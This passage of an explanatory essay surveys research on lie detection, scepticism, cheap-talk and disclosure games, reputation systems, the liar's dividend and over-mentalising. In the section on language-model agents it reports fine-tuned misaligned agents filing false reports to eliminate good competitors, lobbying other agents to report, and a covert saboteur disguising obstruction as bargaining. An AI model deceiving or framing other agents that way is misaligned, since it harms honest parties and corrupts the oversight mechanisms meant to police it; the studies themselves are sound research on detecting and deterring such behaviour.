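*Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* reports Bond and DePaulo's pooled figures, with H at 0.47 and FA at 0.39. If these were one person's scores, d′ would be about 0.20 and c about 0.18, which is a very weak ability to spot lies and a mild lean towards belief. Participants in a 2024 experiment, *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues*, were better at spotting lies, with an average d′ of 0.77. They were also much more trusting, catching 36% of the lies and wrongly suspecting a lie on 15% of trials.

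Suppose a listener decides to be more sceptical and lowers the cut-off until they catch three in four lies. We can use the formulas to calculate how many true statements they would also reject.

| Listener's ability (d′) | Lies caught | Truths rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None (0), like Ivan | 75% | 75% |
| Bond and DePaulo's pooled figures (0.20) | 75% | 68% |
| Participants in the 2024 experiment (0.77) | 75% | 46% |
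| A much better detector (2.0) | 75% | 9% |

To catch 75% of lies instead of 47%, the people in Bond and DePaulo's studies would have to reject 68% of truths instead of 39%. The share of truths they rejected would rise about as much as the share of lies they caught, which would leave them worse off unless lies are common or believing one is very harmful. *Mistrust and negative self-esteem* applies the theory to judgements of trustworthy faces and notes that people's leanings respond to the harms and benefits of each outcome. Leaning towards suspicion may therefore be a sensible way to avoid the more harmful mistake, even for someone who is poor at spotting deception.

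It is harder to say whether suspicion in practice moves only the criterion. *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* (Stel et al., 2020) reviews earlier work and finds that suspicion reliably makes people less inclined to believe, while its effect on accuracy is mixed. In two of the studies it cites, suspicious participants caught more lies and recognised fewer truths, as would happen if their criterion had shifted. *Response* (Stel and van Dijk, 2021) reports that in the 2020 paper's own experiments, participants put in a distrustful frame of mind judged both lies and truths less accurately, partly because they relied on false beliefs about how liars behave. That would be a loss of sensitivity. Levine accepts that distrust makes honest messages harder to recognise, but he doubts that false cues have much to do with it and that the findings are robust.

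Language models show a similar split between their ability to detect lies and their leaning towards judging messages true or false. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) gave models a psychological theory of deception and had them judge whether messages were lies. Models given truth-default theory called more messages true, whether or not they were. Models given the verifiability approach, which looks for details that someone could check, leaned further towards "lie" in four of five datasets once they could retrieve texts about the approach. Retrieval changed the models' leanings in ways that depended on the theory and the dataset, but the study found no such pattern in their accuracy. Giving an agent material about deception may therefore make it more suspicious without making it better at catching lies.

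### Sceptics who keep their old beliefs

Logicians think of sceptics differently. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (van Ditmarsch, 2011) sets out a formal logic of lying with three kinds of listener, who differ only in how they respond to a statement that contradicts their beliefs.

- A credulous listener accepts it anyway and ends up with inconsistent beliefs. Van Ditmarsch's example is the film *The Invention of Lying*, in which a man drinking beer and waving both hands tells his friends that he has only one arm, and they commiserate.
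- A sceptical listener discards the statement and believes what he believed before.
- A revising listener accepts the statement and gives up whatever older beliefs conflict with it.

None of them responds by believing the opposite of what is said. Van Ditmarsch's sceptic would have done better than Ivan in the used-car lot, because he has no prior opinion of the car and would believe Donald's honest "unsafe", but he would also believe Donald if Donald lied. He is sceptical only when he has already made up his mind, and then it makes no difference whether the speaker is lying or telling the truth. If he has wrongly decided that the car is safe, no warning from Donald will change his mind. Van Ditmarsch considers never accepting information that contradicts a belief too weak a response, and becoming inconsistent too strong a one.

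A listener can learn something from a statement even while rejecting it. Van Ditmarsch uses a riddle in which Anne and Bill each hear their own whole number, zero or above, and both know that the two numbers are one apart. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. Anne says, falsely, that she knows Bill's number. Bill knows she is lying, because she must have 2 or 4 and neither would let her work out his number. But he can ask why she tried. If she had 4, she would have known that Bill had 3 or 5 and would see through the lie either way. If she had 2, she would have thought that he might have 1, in which case he could have believed her. Her failed lie therefore gives Bill a reason to think, correctly, that she has 2.

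To draw this conclusion, Bill must think about what Anne thought he might believe. Top, Verbrugge and de Weerd (2026) would count this as second-order theory of mind, because it switches perspective twice. In *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations*, they extend van Ditmarsch's kind of logic to listeners who can manage only a limited number of switches, and work through cases in which a lie is too intricate for the listener to follow. They also cite an earlier study of logic puzzles in which most participants seemed to reason only at the first order. Many people in Bill's position would probably reject Anne's claim without concluding that the opposite is true.

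### When talk costs nothing

So far we have treated q as a fixed property of the source. But a speaker with something to gain chooses his words with the listener's scepticism in mind, and the listener knows it. Game theorists handle this by looking for an equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is a best reply to the other's.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something and a receiver who must act on it. The messages are cheap talk, meaning that sending them does not itself lower the sender's payoff, and the receiver cannot verify them. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple numerical version that fits a building job.

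A contractor has inspected a roof and knows what the repair will cost, which is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100,000. The client, who cannot judge the roof, sets the budget and wants it to match the cost. The contractor wants the budget to be 12,000 above the cost. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the budget and the amount that side wanted.

If the client believed exact figures, the contractor would add 12,000 to the true one. A client who expected this would subtract 12,000, and the contractor would then do better by adding 24,000. The client therefore can't trust an exact figure, but can trust a rough one. In equilibrium, the contractor says "small job" if the repair needs less than 26,000 and "big job" if it needs more, and the client budgets the middle of that range, 13,000 or 63,000. A contractor whose roof needs exactly 26,000 would like a budget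 of 38,000, which is halfway between the two, so he doesn't care which he says. If the roof needs less, he prefers to say "small job", and if it needs more, he prefers to say "big job", so he has no reason to lie.

Let b be the conflict of interest as a fraction of the whole range, here 0.12. Each category must be 4b longer than the one below it. At most seven categories fit when b is 0.01, four when it is 0.04, three when it is 0.08 and two when it is 0.12. Once b reaches 0.25, only one fits, and what the contractor says carries no information.

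The vagueness costs both of them. These are their average losses in the example, measured on a scale where the whole range is 1.

| What the client learns | Client's loss | Contractor's loss |
|---|---|---|
| The exact need | 0 | 0.014 |
| "Small job" or "big job" | 0.035 | 0.050 |
| Nothing | 0.083 | 0.098 |

Before he climbs the ladder, even the contractor would prefer to be bound to tell the whole truth. Crawford and Sobel prove, under some further assumptions, that at this stage both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most categories, and that the receiver does better the closer the two sides' interests are. Unlike Ivan, the client makes no mistake. She discounts the contractor's word exactly as much as she should, and this still leaves both of them worse off than full honesty would.

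Total distrust is also an equilibrium. If the client ignores whatever the contractor tells her, he has no reason to choose his words carefully, so she is right to ignore them. Both would be better off using "small" and "big", but neither can make that change alone.

The client's scepticism is right only if the contractor is as strategic as the theory supposes. In the laboratory studies that Hasani Balyani and colleagues review, people often revealed more than the equilibrium predicts. In their own experiment, eight language models played the sender and showed the same tendency more strongly. Excluding one model that often broke the required format, their messages carried between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much information as the most informative equilibrium allows. The models typically reported the true value plus their own bias; a contractor who did this would add 12,000 every time. Telling the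 models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference, although the stronger ones could state the correct categories when told how many to use.

Against such a sender, a receiver who subtracts the bias recovers nearly the whole truth. If the receiver instead believes every figure, its estimate is off by 0.12 each time, for a loss of about 0.014. That is less than the equilibrium loss of 0.035 and far less than the 0.083 lost by a blanket sceptic who ignores the messages altogether.

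### When silence is suspicious

Distrust has a very different effect when a speaker can withhold evidence but cannot falsify it. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) models a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and earns more commission the more the buyer buys. He can report or conceal any of the data, and he can be vague, but he can't misreport it, perhaps because the buyer can test the product or the law forbids false advertising.

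The buyer in Milgrom's model adopts what he calls "extreme skepticism". She assumes that whatever the salesman leaves out is as bad as his report allows. If he says a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, she concludes that the product only meets it. The salesman's best reply is to reveal everything that matters to her decision.

In Milgrom's proof, the salesman can always disclose everything, so he never makes a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the full facts would. Her opinion is therefore never too low. But a rational buyer's opinions must be right on average, so if they are never too low, they can never be too high either. They always match the facts, so the salesman gains nothing by concealment.

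Here scepticism does the buyer no harm, because she is sceptical only about what the salesman leaves out and believes everything he says. Her scepticism also depends on being able to tell when he is withholding something. If she has time to hear only a few facts, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and Milgrom's buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those, instead of treating every omission as the worst possible news.

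*Good News and Bad News* leaves open what happens when the buyer cannot tell whether a seller is hiding information or has none, a problem that *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* addresses. Suppose that half of all dealers have an inspection report on their car, that half of all cars are sound, and that dealers show good reports and hide bad ones. Two thirds of the silent dealers then have no report. A buyer who assumes that every silent dealer's car is unsound is wrong about a third of those cars.

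People may be too trusting when others withhold information. In a simple disclosure game, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*) found that senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was missing, at least until they had repeated feedback. On average, senders accurately predicted how receivers would react, so they knew they would benefit from staying silent.

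### When lying costs a little

Lying carries no penalty in cheap-talk models and is impossible in Milgrom's model. In most real dealings it carries some penalty, such as a fine, a guilty conscience or a lost customer. In *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, Kartik (2003) found that a very small penalty makes very little difference in a model based on Crawford and Sobel's, because communication comes arbitrarily close to pure cheap talk as the penalty for misreporting shrinks.

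Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, reach a very different result by splitting the cost into a lying cost and a deception cost. For example, a manager might report on her division to head office and gain if head office thinks well of it. Accounting rules prescribe a figure, but they are too crude to capture the division's condition exactly. Her lying cost grows with the distance between her report and the prescribed figure, while her deception cost grows with the distance between what head office ends up believing and what she believes.

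As long as the deception cost is above zero, shrinking the lying cost towards zero makes the manager's reports more informative, until they reveal everything she knows. The formulas give the following results when the manager knows the division's true condition, the accounting noise is as large as the ordinary variation between divisions, and the deception cost is 1. Exaggeration is measured in standard deviations of the division's condition.

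| Lying cost | Average exaggeration | Share of head office's uncertainty that remains | Manager's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 28% | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 1% | 4.2 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.01% | 49 |

When the deception cost is low, the manager can depart from the prescribed figure to correct for the crudeness of the rules, and the cost gives her a reason to do so. Her reports become more informative and head office responds to them more strongly, which tempts her to inflate them. But she inflates them all by the same amount, and head office, knowing that amount, subtracts it. Head office therefore learns almost everything from the reports, even though they would be very misleading if taken literally.

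The manager suffers a large loss from this, and Bertomeu and Cheynel expect that anyone in her position would refuse to report at all if she could. They find that a large deception cost combined with a moderate lying cost can achieve nearly the same clarity while keeping her loss bounded. They consider only linear strategies for reports and beliefs, and they place no limit on exaggeration. Earlier models set a maximum report, which can prevent full revelation because senders with the best news cannot report anything higher. If the lying cost is exactly zero, the linear strategies convey nothing, and only rough categories like the contractor's can carry information.

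The lying cost also gives a listener who begins in total distrust a reason to start listening. If head office ignores every report, the manager gains nothing by inflating hers, so even a tiny lying cost is enough to make her report the prescribed figure. That figure is informative, so head office does better by listening to it. Bertomeu and Cheynel show that if each side keeps adopting its best reply to the other, head office arrives at the same discount whether it began by ignoring every report or by believing every report. This correction doesn't happen for the client who ignores her contractor, because he has no lying cost.

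## Can a deceiver exploit distrust on purpose?

A deceiver can exploit distrust by telling the truth to someone who will not believe it, by spreading false complaints so that honest agents stop trusting one another, or by calling true evidence fake. False complaints have worked in simulations, and calling true evidence fake has worked in survey experiments. People also try to deceive by telling the truth, but in laboratory experiments this usually fails because most listeners believe them.

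### Telling the truth in order to be disbelieved

In the 2019 model, Donald misleads Ivan with an honest answer only by accident. To do it on purpose, he would normally need one more layer of theory of mind. The Donald of the model thinks about what Ivan believes about the car. A shrewder Donald would also think about what Ivan believes about Donald, and would see that a buyer who takes him for a liar will hear "unsafe" and conclude "safe". (A dealer who had simply noticed that this buyer always does the opposite of what he hears could manage without the extra layer.)

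If this Donald could read Ivan's trust accurately, he could always make Ivan conclude that the unsafe car was safe. He would lie when Ivan's trust was above the threshold and tell the truth when it was below. Changing the threshold would change only which answer Donald gave, so Ivan's scepticism would no longer protect him even from a reckless Donald.

*Who's the deceiver?* (Blazquiz-Pulido, Polonio and Bilancini, 2024) describes a version in which the buyer does think about the dealer's motives. A dealer makes more profit on a cheap car than on an expensive one. She truthfully tells the buyer that the cheap car is a lemon and that he should buy the expensive one. He wrongly assumes that she earns more on the expensive car, takes her advice for the usual attempt to make him spend more, and buys the lemon.

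### A game of hide-and-seek

In a simple game, a hider puts a coin in one of two boxes and tells a seeker which box it is in, truthfully or not. The seeker opens one box and keeps the coin if it is there. Otherwise the hider keeps it.

Let r be the probability that the seeker opens the box the hider names. The seeker then finds the coin with probability r if the hider tells the truth, and 1 − r if the hider lies. A hider who knows r tells the truth or lies, whichever is worse for the seeker.

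| How often the seeker opens the named box | Finds the coin if the hider tells the truth | Finds the coin if the hider lies | Hider's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | 0% | Lie |
| Three times in four | 75% | 25% | Lie |
| Half the time | 50% | 50% | Either |
| One time in four | 25% | 75% | Tell the truth |
| Never | 0% | 100% | Tell the truth |

A sceptic who always believes the opposite of what they are told is as predictable as a listener who always believes what they are told, and does just as badly. The most a seeker can guarantee against any hider is provably an even chance, which they get by ignoring what the hider says and tossing a coin to choose a box.

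A seeker who ignores the hider can still be exploited if their choices are predictable in some other way. For example, a seeker who always opens the left box will lose to a hider who always uses the right one. Donald, however, does not choose whether the car is safe, so he cannot manipulate a buyer who ignores him, even one who makes the same decision every time. But that buyer also misses any true information Donald would have provided.

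### When some players are naive

Lying to an opponent sometimes works, even though it would gain hiders nothing if all seekers were rational and knew the hiders were too. Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, begins with the Allies' decision in 1944 to feint at Calais and land in Normandy. He explains such lies with a model of sophisticated and naive players. Naive listeners follow a fixed rule, such as believing every message or inverting every message. Sophisticated players know how common each type is and choose their best reply.

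Crawford proves that sophisticated players can either exploit naive ones without fooling each other or make choices that protect everyone from exploitation. Hide-and-seek can produce either outcome if all hiders are sophisticated and cannot tell which type of seeker they face.

Suppose that 60 of every 100 seekers always believe the hider, 20 always do the opposite of what the hider says, and 20 are sophisticated. The hider lies, which fools the 60 believers. The sophisticated seekers expect this and open the other box. Lying is still the hider's better choice, because telling the truth would send only the other 40 to the wrong box.

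Now suppose that 60 seekers always invert and 20 always believe. The hider tells the truth, the 60 sceptics open the wrong box, and the 20 sophisticated seekers take the hider at his word. A hider can therefore regularly deceive by telling the truth when most seekers are blanket sceptics.

The outcome changes if no fixed rule has a majority. With 40 believers, 20 inverters and 40 sophisticated seekers, a hider who always lied would beat only the believers, because the sophisticated seekers would all invert. He would then do better to tell the truth, but the sophisticated seekers would respond by believing him. The outcome is stable only if the hider lies at random half the time and the sophisticated seekers open the named box a quarter of the time. On average, 50 of the 100 seekers then open the named box, so the hider does equally well by lying or telling the truth. Even the believers find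 the coin half the time, because the sophisticated seekers' unpredictability leaves the hider with nothing to gain from targeting them.

Crawford's model does not settle how many real listeners believe what they are told and how many believe the opposite, which is a question for experiments. It also treats the mix of players as fixed, but a buyer who suspects that the dealer is being honest in order to be disbelieved can reason one step further. The dealer can then do the same, with no obvious place to stop.

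### How often people try it

Sutter (2007), in *Deception through telling the truth?!*, ran an experiment with 285 pairs of people in Jena, Germany. The sender in each pair knew what two options would pay. Option A was always better for the receiver and option B for the sender. The sender told the receiver that one of the options would earn them more, and the receiver then chose one. Sutter also asked the senders which option they expected the receiver to choose.

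Across three versions with different payoffs, between 25% and 32% of senders told the truth while expecting the receiver to choose the other option. Senders had the most to gain in the version that paid them €15 for option B and €5 for option A. In that version, 41% told the truth, and about four in five of them expected the receiver not to follow their advice. Sutter argues that researchers who count only false messages underestimate how often people try to deceive.

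The tactic was a poor one because about 72% of receivers followed the message they got, including 74% in the version with the most at stake for senders. If receivers followed true and false messages equally often, telling the truth in that version would have earned a sender about €7.60 on average, compared with about €12.40 for lying. Senders who tried to exploit distrust had overestimated it. However, Sutter told the receivers nothing about the payoffs, so they had no sign that the sender's interests conflicted with theirs. People who expect such a conflict, such as used-car buyers, might do the opposite of what a message recommends more often.

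Some senders may also have told the truth on principle while expecting not to be believed. To check, Sutter videotaped the discussions of teams playing the game and found that the vast majority of teams that told the truth did intend to mislead. Blazquiz-Pulido and colleagues checked individuals by having each sender also play a version in which the message itself decided the outcome. A sender who gave the receiver the better option in that version was probably not trying to cheat in the ordinary game.

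By this test, about 40% of the senders who seemed to be deceiving with the truth were only pessimistic about being believed, while about 25% of those who seemed honest were probably trying to deceive with the truth and hiding it from the experimenters. Some senders do use this tactic, but their messages and stated expectations are not enough to measure how common it is.

Only about 9% of receivers told Blazquiz-Pulido and colleagues that they had ignored the message, which is the safe strategy in hide-and-seek. These receivers went against the sender's recommendation more often than the others did, so some of them may have been inverting the message rather than ignoring it.

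### Turning honest agents against each other

A deceiver can also create distrust between agents who would otherwise cooperate. Many markets use reputation systems, which pool reports of how each partner has behaved. Falsely reporting that a good partner behaved badly is called bad-mouthing. A rival might do this to win the partner's customers, who then lose a good supplier.

Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006), in *TRAVOS*, present a trust model for software agents that have to deal with inaccurate reports. It starts from a standard formula:

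trust level = (successes + 1) / (successes + failures + 2)

With no evidence, the trust level is 0.5. A supplier that has made eight deliveries to a purchaser, all on time, scores 9/10, or 0.90. Suppose a rival then reports ten late deliveries that never happened. If the purchaser adds them to the record, the supplier's score falls to 9/20, or 0.45, and a sceptical purchaser with a threshold of 0.75 goes elsewhere. Three false reports would have been enough, because 9/13 is about 0.69.

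The formula doesn't limit how much experience an informant can claim. In an example from Teacy and colleagues, a score based on about 800 dealings is 0.66. A single informant who claims about 10,000 dealings, half of them failures, lowers it to 0.51.

TRAVOS deals with this by comparing the informant's earlier, similar ratings with how the rated partners then treated the purchaser. From this it estimates the probability that the new rating is accurate. The lower that probability, the closer TRAVOS moves the rating to a state of no information. The table shows the method applied to the rival's ten false complaints, with ratings sorted into five equal bands.

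| How the purchaser treats the complaints | Supplier's score |
|---|---|
| Never hears them | 0.90 |
| Takes them at face value | 0.45 |
| Uses TRAVOS, with no record of the rival's accuracy | 0.84 |
| Uses TRAVOS, after 8 of 10 dealings with partners the rival rated this badly went well | 0.90 |

An informant with no record starts with an estimated accuracy of 0.2, so the ten complaints count for less than one failure. This protects the supplier, but it would discount a newcomer's true warning about a bad supplier just as much.

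A purchaser using TRAVOS suspends belief in reports from informants it distrusts, but does not invert them. If it did invert them, a distrusted informant who knew this could harm a rival supplier by praising it.

The evidence that this works comes from simulations. Teacy and colleagues had 20 informants report on 101 partners of varying reliability. The lying informants made good partners look bad and bad partners look good. When half the informants lied, TRAVOS still estimated reliability better than an agent that gave every partner 0.5. When all of them lied, it did worse than that agent, although it improved with experience. With half the informants lying, adding their reports to the purchaser's own experience could temporarily make its estimates worse if it had only ten past dealings with each informant, but not if it had twenty.

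These simulated liars lied about everyone, which makes them relatively easy to catch. A rival who lied about only one competitor and rated every other supplier honestly would keep a good record, so TRAVOS would treat the false report as reliable.

### False reports by language-model agents

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated language-model agents that marketed products on social media, competed as chatbots or fished a shared lake. Training on bad advice and insecure code had made half the agents in the main experiment misaligned. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and at first every report removed its target from the competition.

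In the marketing and chatbot settings, the misaligned agents filed many false reports, although nobody had trained them to. Good agents were removed from the competition nearly as quickly as bad ones. In the fishing setting, the misaligned agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that these accurate reports were also self-interested, because a marketing agent gains from removing any competitor, but a fishing agent gains most from removing those that take too many fish. In rare cases, misaligned agents also messaged others to get them to file reports.

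Having a small language model check each report improved results in all twelve combinations of setting and type of bad agent. Ye and Steinhardt also tried punishing false reports by removing every agent whose report failed the check. This worked very well against agents instructed to abuse the system, but against the misaligned chatbots it did worse than removing agents at random, partly because good agents sometimes file mistaken reports.

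The most dependable method gave each agent a reputation that determined how much its reports counted:

reputation = (2 + valid reports) / (3 + valid reports + penalty)

The penalty grows with each false report. If it is 3 points for the first, it is 6 for the second and 9 for the third. The score of an agent with no valid reports then drops from 0.67 to 0.33 after one false report and to 0.17 after two. The agent stays in the competition, but the system soon ignores its reports. This method came first or second in eleven of the twelve combinations. It also makes it harder for a rival to offset false reports by mixing in true ones, though a single false report from an agent with a long honest record would still influence the system.

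A deceiver can also cause trouble between honest agents without making a formal complaint. In the negotiations studied in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), a covert saboteur disguises obstruction as hard bargaining, so honest parties may suspect one another.

### Calling true evidence fake

Once buyers know that rivals file false complaints, a bad supplier can claim that rivals made up the genuine complaints against him. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the benefit of such an excuse the liar's dividend. They were writing about deepfakes, realistic fake recordings made with AI. According to the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, their theory is that false claims that a real recording is fake become more persuasive as people learn how realistic fakes can be.

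Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a politician made an offensive remark in private. If he did, there is a 50% chance that a recording will surface. If he didn't, there is a 1% chance that someone will circulate a fake. A listener who hears a recording should be about 93% sure that he made the remark. If the chance of a fake rises to 10%, the listener should be only about 56% sure, even if the recording is real.

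This loss of confidence is rational, but it comes from how common fakes are, not from the politician's denial. If guilty and innocent politicians are equally likely to call a recording fake, the denial is no evidence either way.

Suspending belief would have saved Ivan from the unsafe car, but it does not help against the politician. He succeeds if listeners are too unsure of the story to hold it against him, even if they don't believe the opposite.

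Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested such claims in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants read or watched a real story about one of four politicians, two from each party, who had said something offensive or embarrassing. In four of the studies, some participants then saw no response from the politician. Others saw an invented response that called the story false and either stressed how hard it is to know what is true these days or blamed political opponents.

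When the story was in writing, the appeal to uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations across the four studies, compared with silence, and blaming opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first study, 44% of people who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw one of the false claims. Even supporters of the opposing party became somewhat more favourable.

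The claims mostly failed against video, with an effect in only one of four comparisons. Blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022, but not in February 2021. This may be because more people had heard of deepfakes by the later study, or because that study took place just after an election, when party loyalties may have been stronger. Convincing fake video has since become much easier to make, so video may no longer protect as well against such claims.

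There is weaker evidence that the claims worked by making people doubt the story. Three of the studies found no significant effect on belief in the scandal. The fifth asked more clearly whether the politician "really said" the words, and agreement fell from 44% to about 35%. Schiff and colleagues suggest that some people may also have liked seeing the politician stand up to the media. The claims did not reduce trust in the media compared with silence, but trust was already low, at 23% to 33% among participants who saw no response.

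The remaining study compared the appeal to uncertainty with an apology and with a plain denial that did not mention misinformation. The appeal to uncertainty raised support by 0.10 standard deviations more than the apology did. It raised support by 0.06 standard deviations more than the plain denial, but this difference was not statistically significant. The experiments therefore show that falsely calling a written story fake can increase support, but not that it increases it more than an ordinary denial does. Schiff and colleagues did not vary participants' initial suspicion, so they could not test whether general distrust makes the lie more effective.

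## What does it cost to read too much strategy into a partner's behaviour?

An agent that assumes a simple partner is following a clever strategy can get worse terms than an agent that thinks less deeply. In the clearest simulated case, it loses money by accepting poor offers that its partner would have raised after a refusal.

Over-mentalising means explaining someone's behaviour by more elaborate reasoning than actually produced it. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a friend who does not wave back in the street because he has not noticed the wave. The person who waved could assume this, or decide that the friend saw the wave and ignored it, or even that he went to that street to hurt them by ignoring it. Each successive explanation assumes that the friend gave more thought to the person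 who waved.

### Agents that model one another

The 2024 simulations use the interactive partially observable Markov decision process (IPOMDP), a framework that Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi set out in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2005). An ordinary partially observable Markov decision process describes an agent that has to act without seeing everything that matters, such as a driver in fog. In the interactive version, the things the agent cannot see include its partner's beliefs and aims.

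Each agent assigns a probability to every type its partner might be. Whenever the partner acts, the agent updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, weighting each type by how likely it was to act that way. It then picks the action with the highest expected total payoff, taking into account how that action will affect what its partner believes and does later. Any deception or scepticism comes from this pursuit of payoff, since the agents have no trust threshold and get no reward for lying or for catching a lie.

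Alon and his co-authors add the strict rule that each agent models its partner as exactly one level less sophisticated than itself. They had already used this rule in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023). Depth starts at −1, for an agent that models nobody, and the two roles in each game alternate as depth increases.

| Depth of mentalising | Whom the agent models | 2023 game | 2024 game |
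|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Nobody | Naive buyer | Random sender, reactive sender |
| 0 | A partner at −1 | Trusting seller | Simple receiver |
| 1 | A partner at 0 | Bluffing buyer | Posing sender |
| 2 | A partner at 1 | Sceptical seller | Deep receiver |
| 3 | A partner at 2 | Deepest buyer | (none) |

### A buyer who hides her taste

In the 2023 game, a buyer enters a T-shaped shop with an apple at the end of one arm and an orange at the end of the other. She chooses one and eats it, and the distance she walks is subtracted from her payoff. The seller sees her choice and sets a price for each fruit, and she must then buy one of the fruits. He knows the distances but not how much she likes each fruit. Her values for the two fruits add to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

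Suppose the apple is 1 step away and the orange is 9 steps away, and she values the apple at 0.5 and the orange at 9.5. The payoffs below are a worked example that leaves out the small random element in the agents' choices.

A naive buyer takes the orange because it gains her 0.5 after the walk, while the apple would lose her 0.5. The trusting seller reasons that only someone who values an orange at 9 or more would walk 9 steps for it, so he charges just under 9. She buys it and gains about another 0.5, for a total of about 1.

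A bluffing buyer foresees that price. She buys the apple she doesn't want and loses 0.5. The seller learns very little from this, only that she seems to value the apple at 1 or more, and his best price for each fruit is about 5. She then buys the orange for about 5 and gains 4.5. Her total gain is about 4, and the seller's income drops from about 9 to about 5.

She also bluffs in less obvious ways. When the apple is 7 steps away, she usually takes it only if she values it at about 7.5 or more, whereas a naive buyer would take it if she valued it at 7 or more. The seller therefore underestimates how much she likes apples. When both fruits are 5 steps away and she values the apple at 6, she is equally likely to take either one, but the seller would expect her to take the apple almost every time.

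Alon and colleagues use mutual information to measure how much the buyer hides. It is the average amount by which seeing her choice reduces an observer's uncertainty about her taste. Without the random element, a naive buyer's choice would carry 1 bit when the fruits are equally far away and about 0.47 bits when the apple is 1 step away. A bluffing buyer takes an apple 1 step away whichever fruit she prefers, so her choice carries no information about her taste.

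### The seller who discounts the signal

The sceptical seller knows about the bluff. When the buyer takes an apple 1 step away, he leaves his beliefs unchanged and charges 5 for each fruit. He reaches this suspension by working out that he can learn nothing from her choice, without applying a threshold. When the apple is further away, she has to walk further to bluff, so he begins to raise its price, though more slowly than the distance increases.

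The sceptical seller still trusts some of the buyer's actions. If she walks to the more distant fruit, he takes this as very strong evidence that she likes it, and he is more convinced than the trusting seller would be, because a bluffing buyer would normally have taken the nearer one.

In the worked example, scepticism corrects the seller's false belief but earns him almost nothing. The trusting seller charges the bluffing buyer about 5 for the orange because she has misled him, and the sceptical seller charges 5 because he has learned nothing. Either way, she gets an orange worth 9.5 to her for about half that.

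The deepest buyer knows that her bluff no longer fools the seller, but she still takes the apple, at a loss of 0.5. If she went straight to the orange, he would take it as proof that she loved oranges and charge at least 9. When the fruits are at similar distances, he still treats her choices as informative, so she can gain a little by shifting them slightly to mislead him. Alon and colleagues conclude that, at least in games like this one, the benefits of greater depth level off. One step of deception provokes broad scepticism, which leaves little room for further deception.

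They also warn that a sceptical agent may meet a naive partner. A naive buyer takes a nearby apple only if she thinks it is worth the walk, but the sceptical seller would ignore even that modest clue. The 2024 study simulates this kind of mismatch in a game where it does much more harm.

### A sender who pretends to be random

In an ultimatum game, a sender offers a receiver part of 1 unit of money. If the receiver accepts, they split it that way, and if she refuses, both get nothing. Alon and colleagues had simulated agents play 12 rounds and averaged the results over 20 random seeds for each pairing. All the agents except the random sender have a minimum amount they want, which is 0.1 or 0.5 for senders and 0 or 0.35 for receivers.

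The random sender picks each offer at random and ignores the receiver's replies. The reactive sender opens with an offer at or near zero and raises it only after a refusal, up to the highest offer the sender's own minimum allows.

A simple receiver considers only these senders, and one offer is usually enough for her to tell a random sender from a reactive one. Suppose that offers come in steps of 0.1 and that she starts by giving equal probability to the random sender and to each of the two reactive senders, who have different minimums. A random sender opens with 0 one time in eleven, while a reactive sender almost always does. If the first offer is 0, the probability that the sender is random falls from 33% to about 4%. If the first offer is 0.3, the sender is almost certainly random.

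The receiver's best policy with a reactive sender is to refuse his offers until they have risen far enough, which is half the money if her minimum is 0. With a random sender, she does best to accept any offer above her minimum, because refusing would not change his next offer.

The posing sender exploits that second policy. He opens with an offer between 0.1 and 0.4, which convinces her that he is random, and then offers as little as she will accept. She does not grow more suspicious as the low offers continue, though she should. A random sender is as likely to offer 0.1 twelve times in a row as to make any other particular sequence of offers, so the repetition does not count against the random type. Bayes' rule only compares the types on her list, and his opening offer has already ruled out the reactive ones.

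A deep receiver's suspicion helps her when she faces a posing sender, because the strategy she suspects is real. She has this type of sender on her list, so she recognises him and deceives him in turn, refusing low offers as though her minimum were 0.35 when it is really 0. A posing sender who wants to keep at least 0.5 then improves his offers, while one who wants only 0.1 hardly changes his because they were already fairly generous. The sender still earns more than she does, because he has the advantage in this game, but the gap is smaller than with a simple receiver.

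### How the deep receiver loses to a simple sender

The deep receiver's extra reasoning hurts her when the sender really is random. She needs about 5 rounds on average to recognise him, compared with 2 for the simple receiver, because his offers might also come from a sender posing as random. Any offer she refuses in the meantime is lost, since he does not respond to refusals. In an earlier ten-round version of the game, deep receivers lost some of their reward this way.

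She loses more to a reactive sender. She considers only random and posing senders, because the one-step rule excludes reactive ones. When a reactive sender opens with almost nothing, she rules out a posing sender, who would have offered more, and concludes that he is random. Further evidence cannot correct her, because Bayes' rule never raises the probability of a type that starts at zero.

The deep receiver believes her partner is acting at random, so she accepts most of his offers. He raises his offers only after a refusal, so they stay low. The simple receiver would have refused and learned that this leads him to offer more. The deep receiver never tries this because she wrongly believes it would be pointless.

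By a rough calculation, she earns 1.2 if his offers stay at 0.1 and she accepts all twelve. A simple receiver who refused for six rounds and then accepted 0.5 in each of the other six would earn 3.

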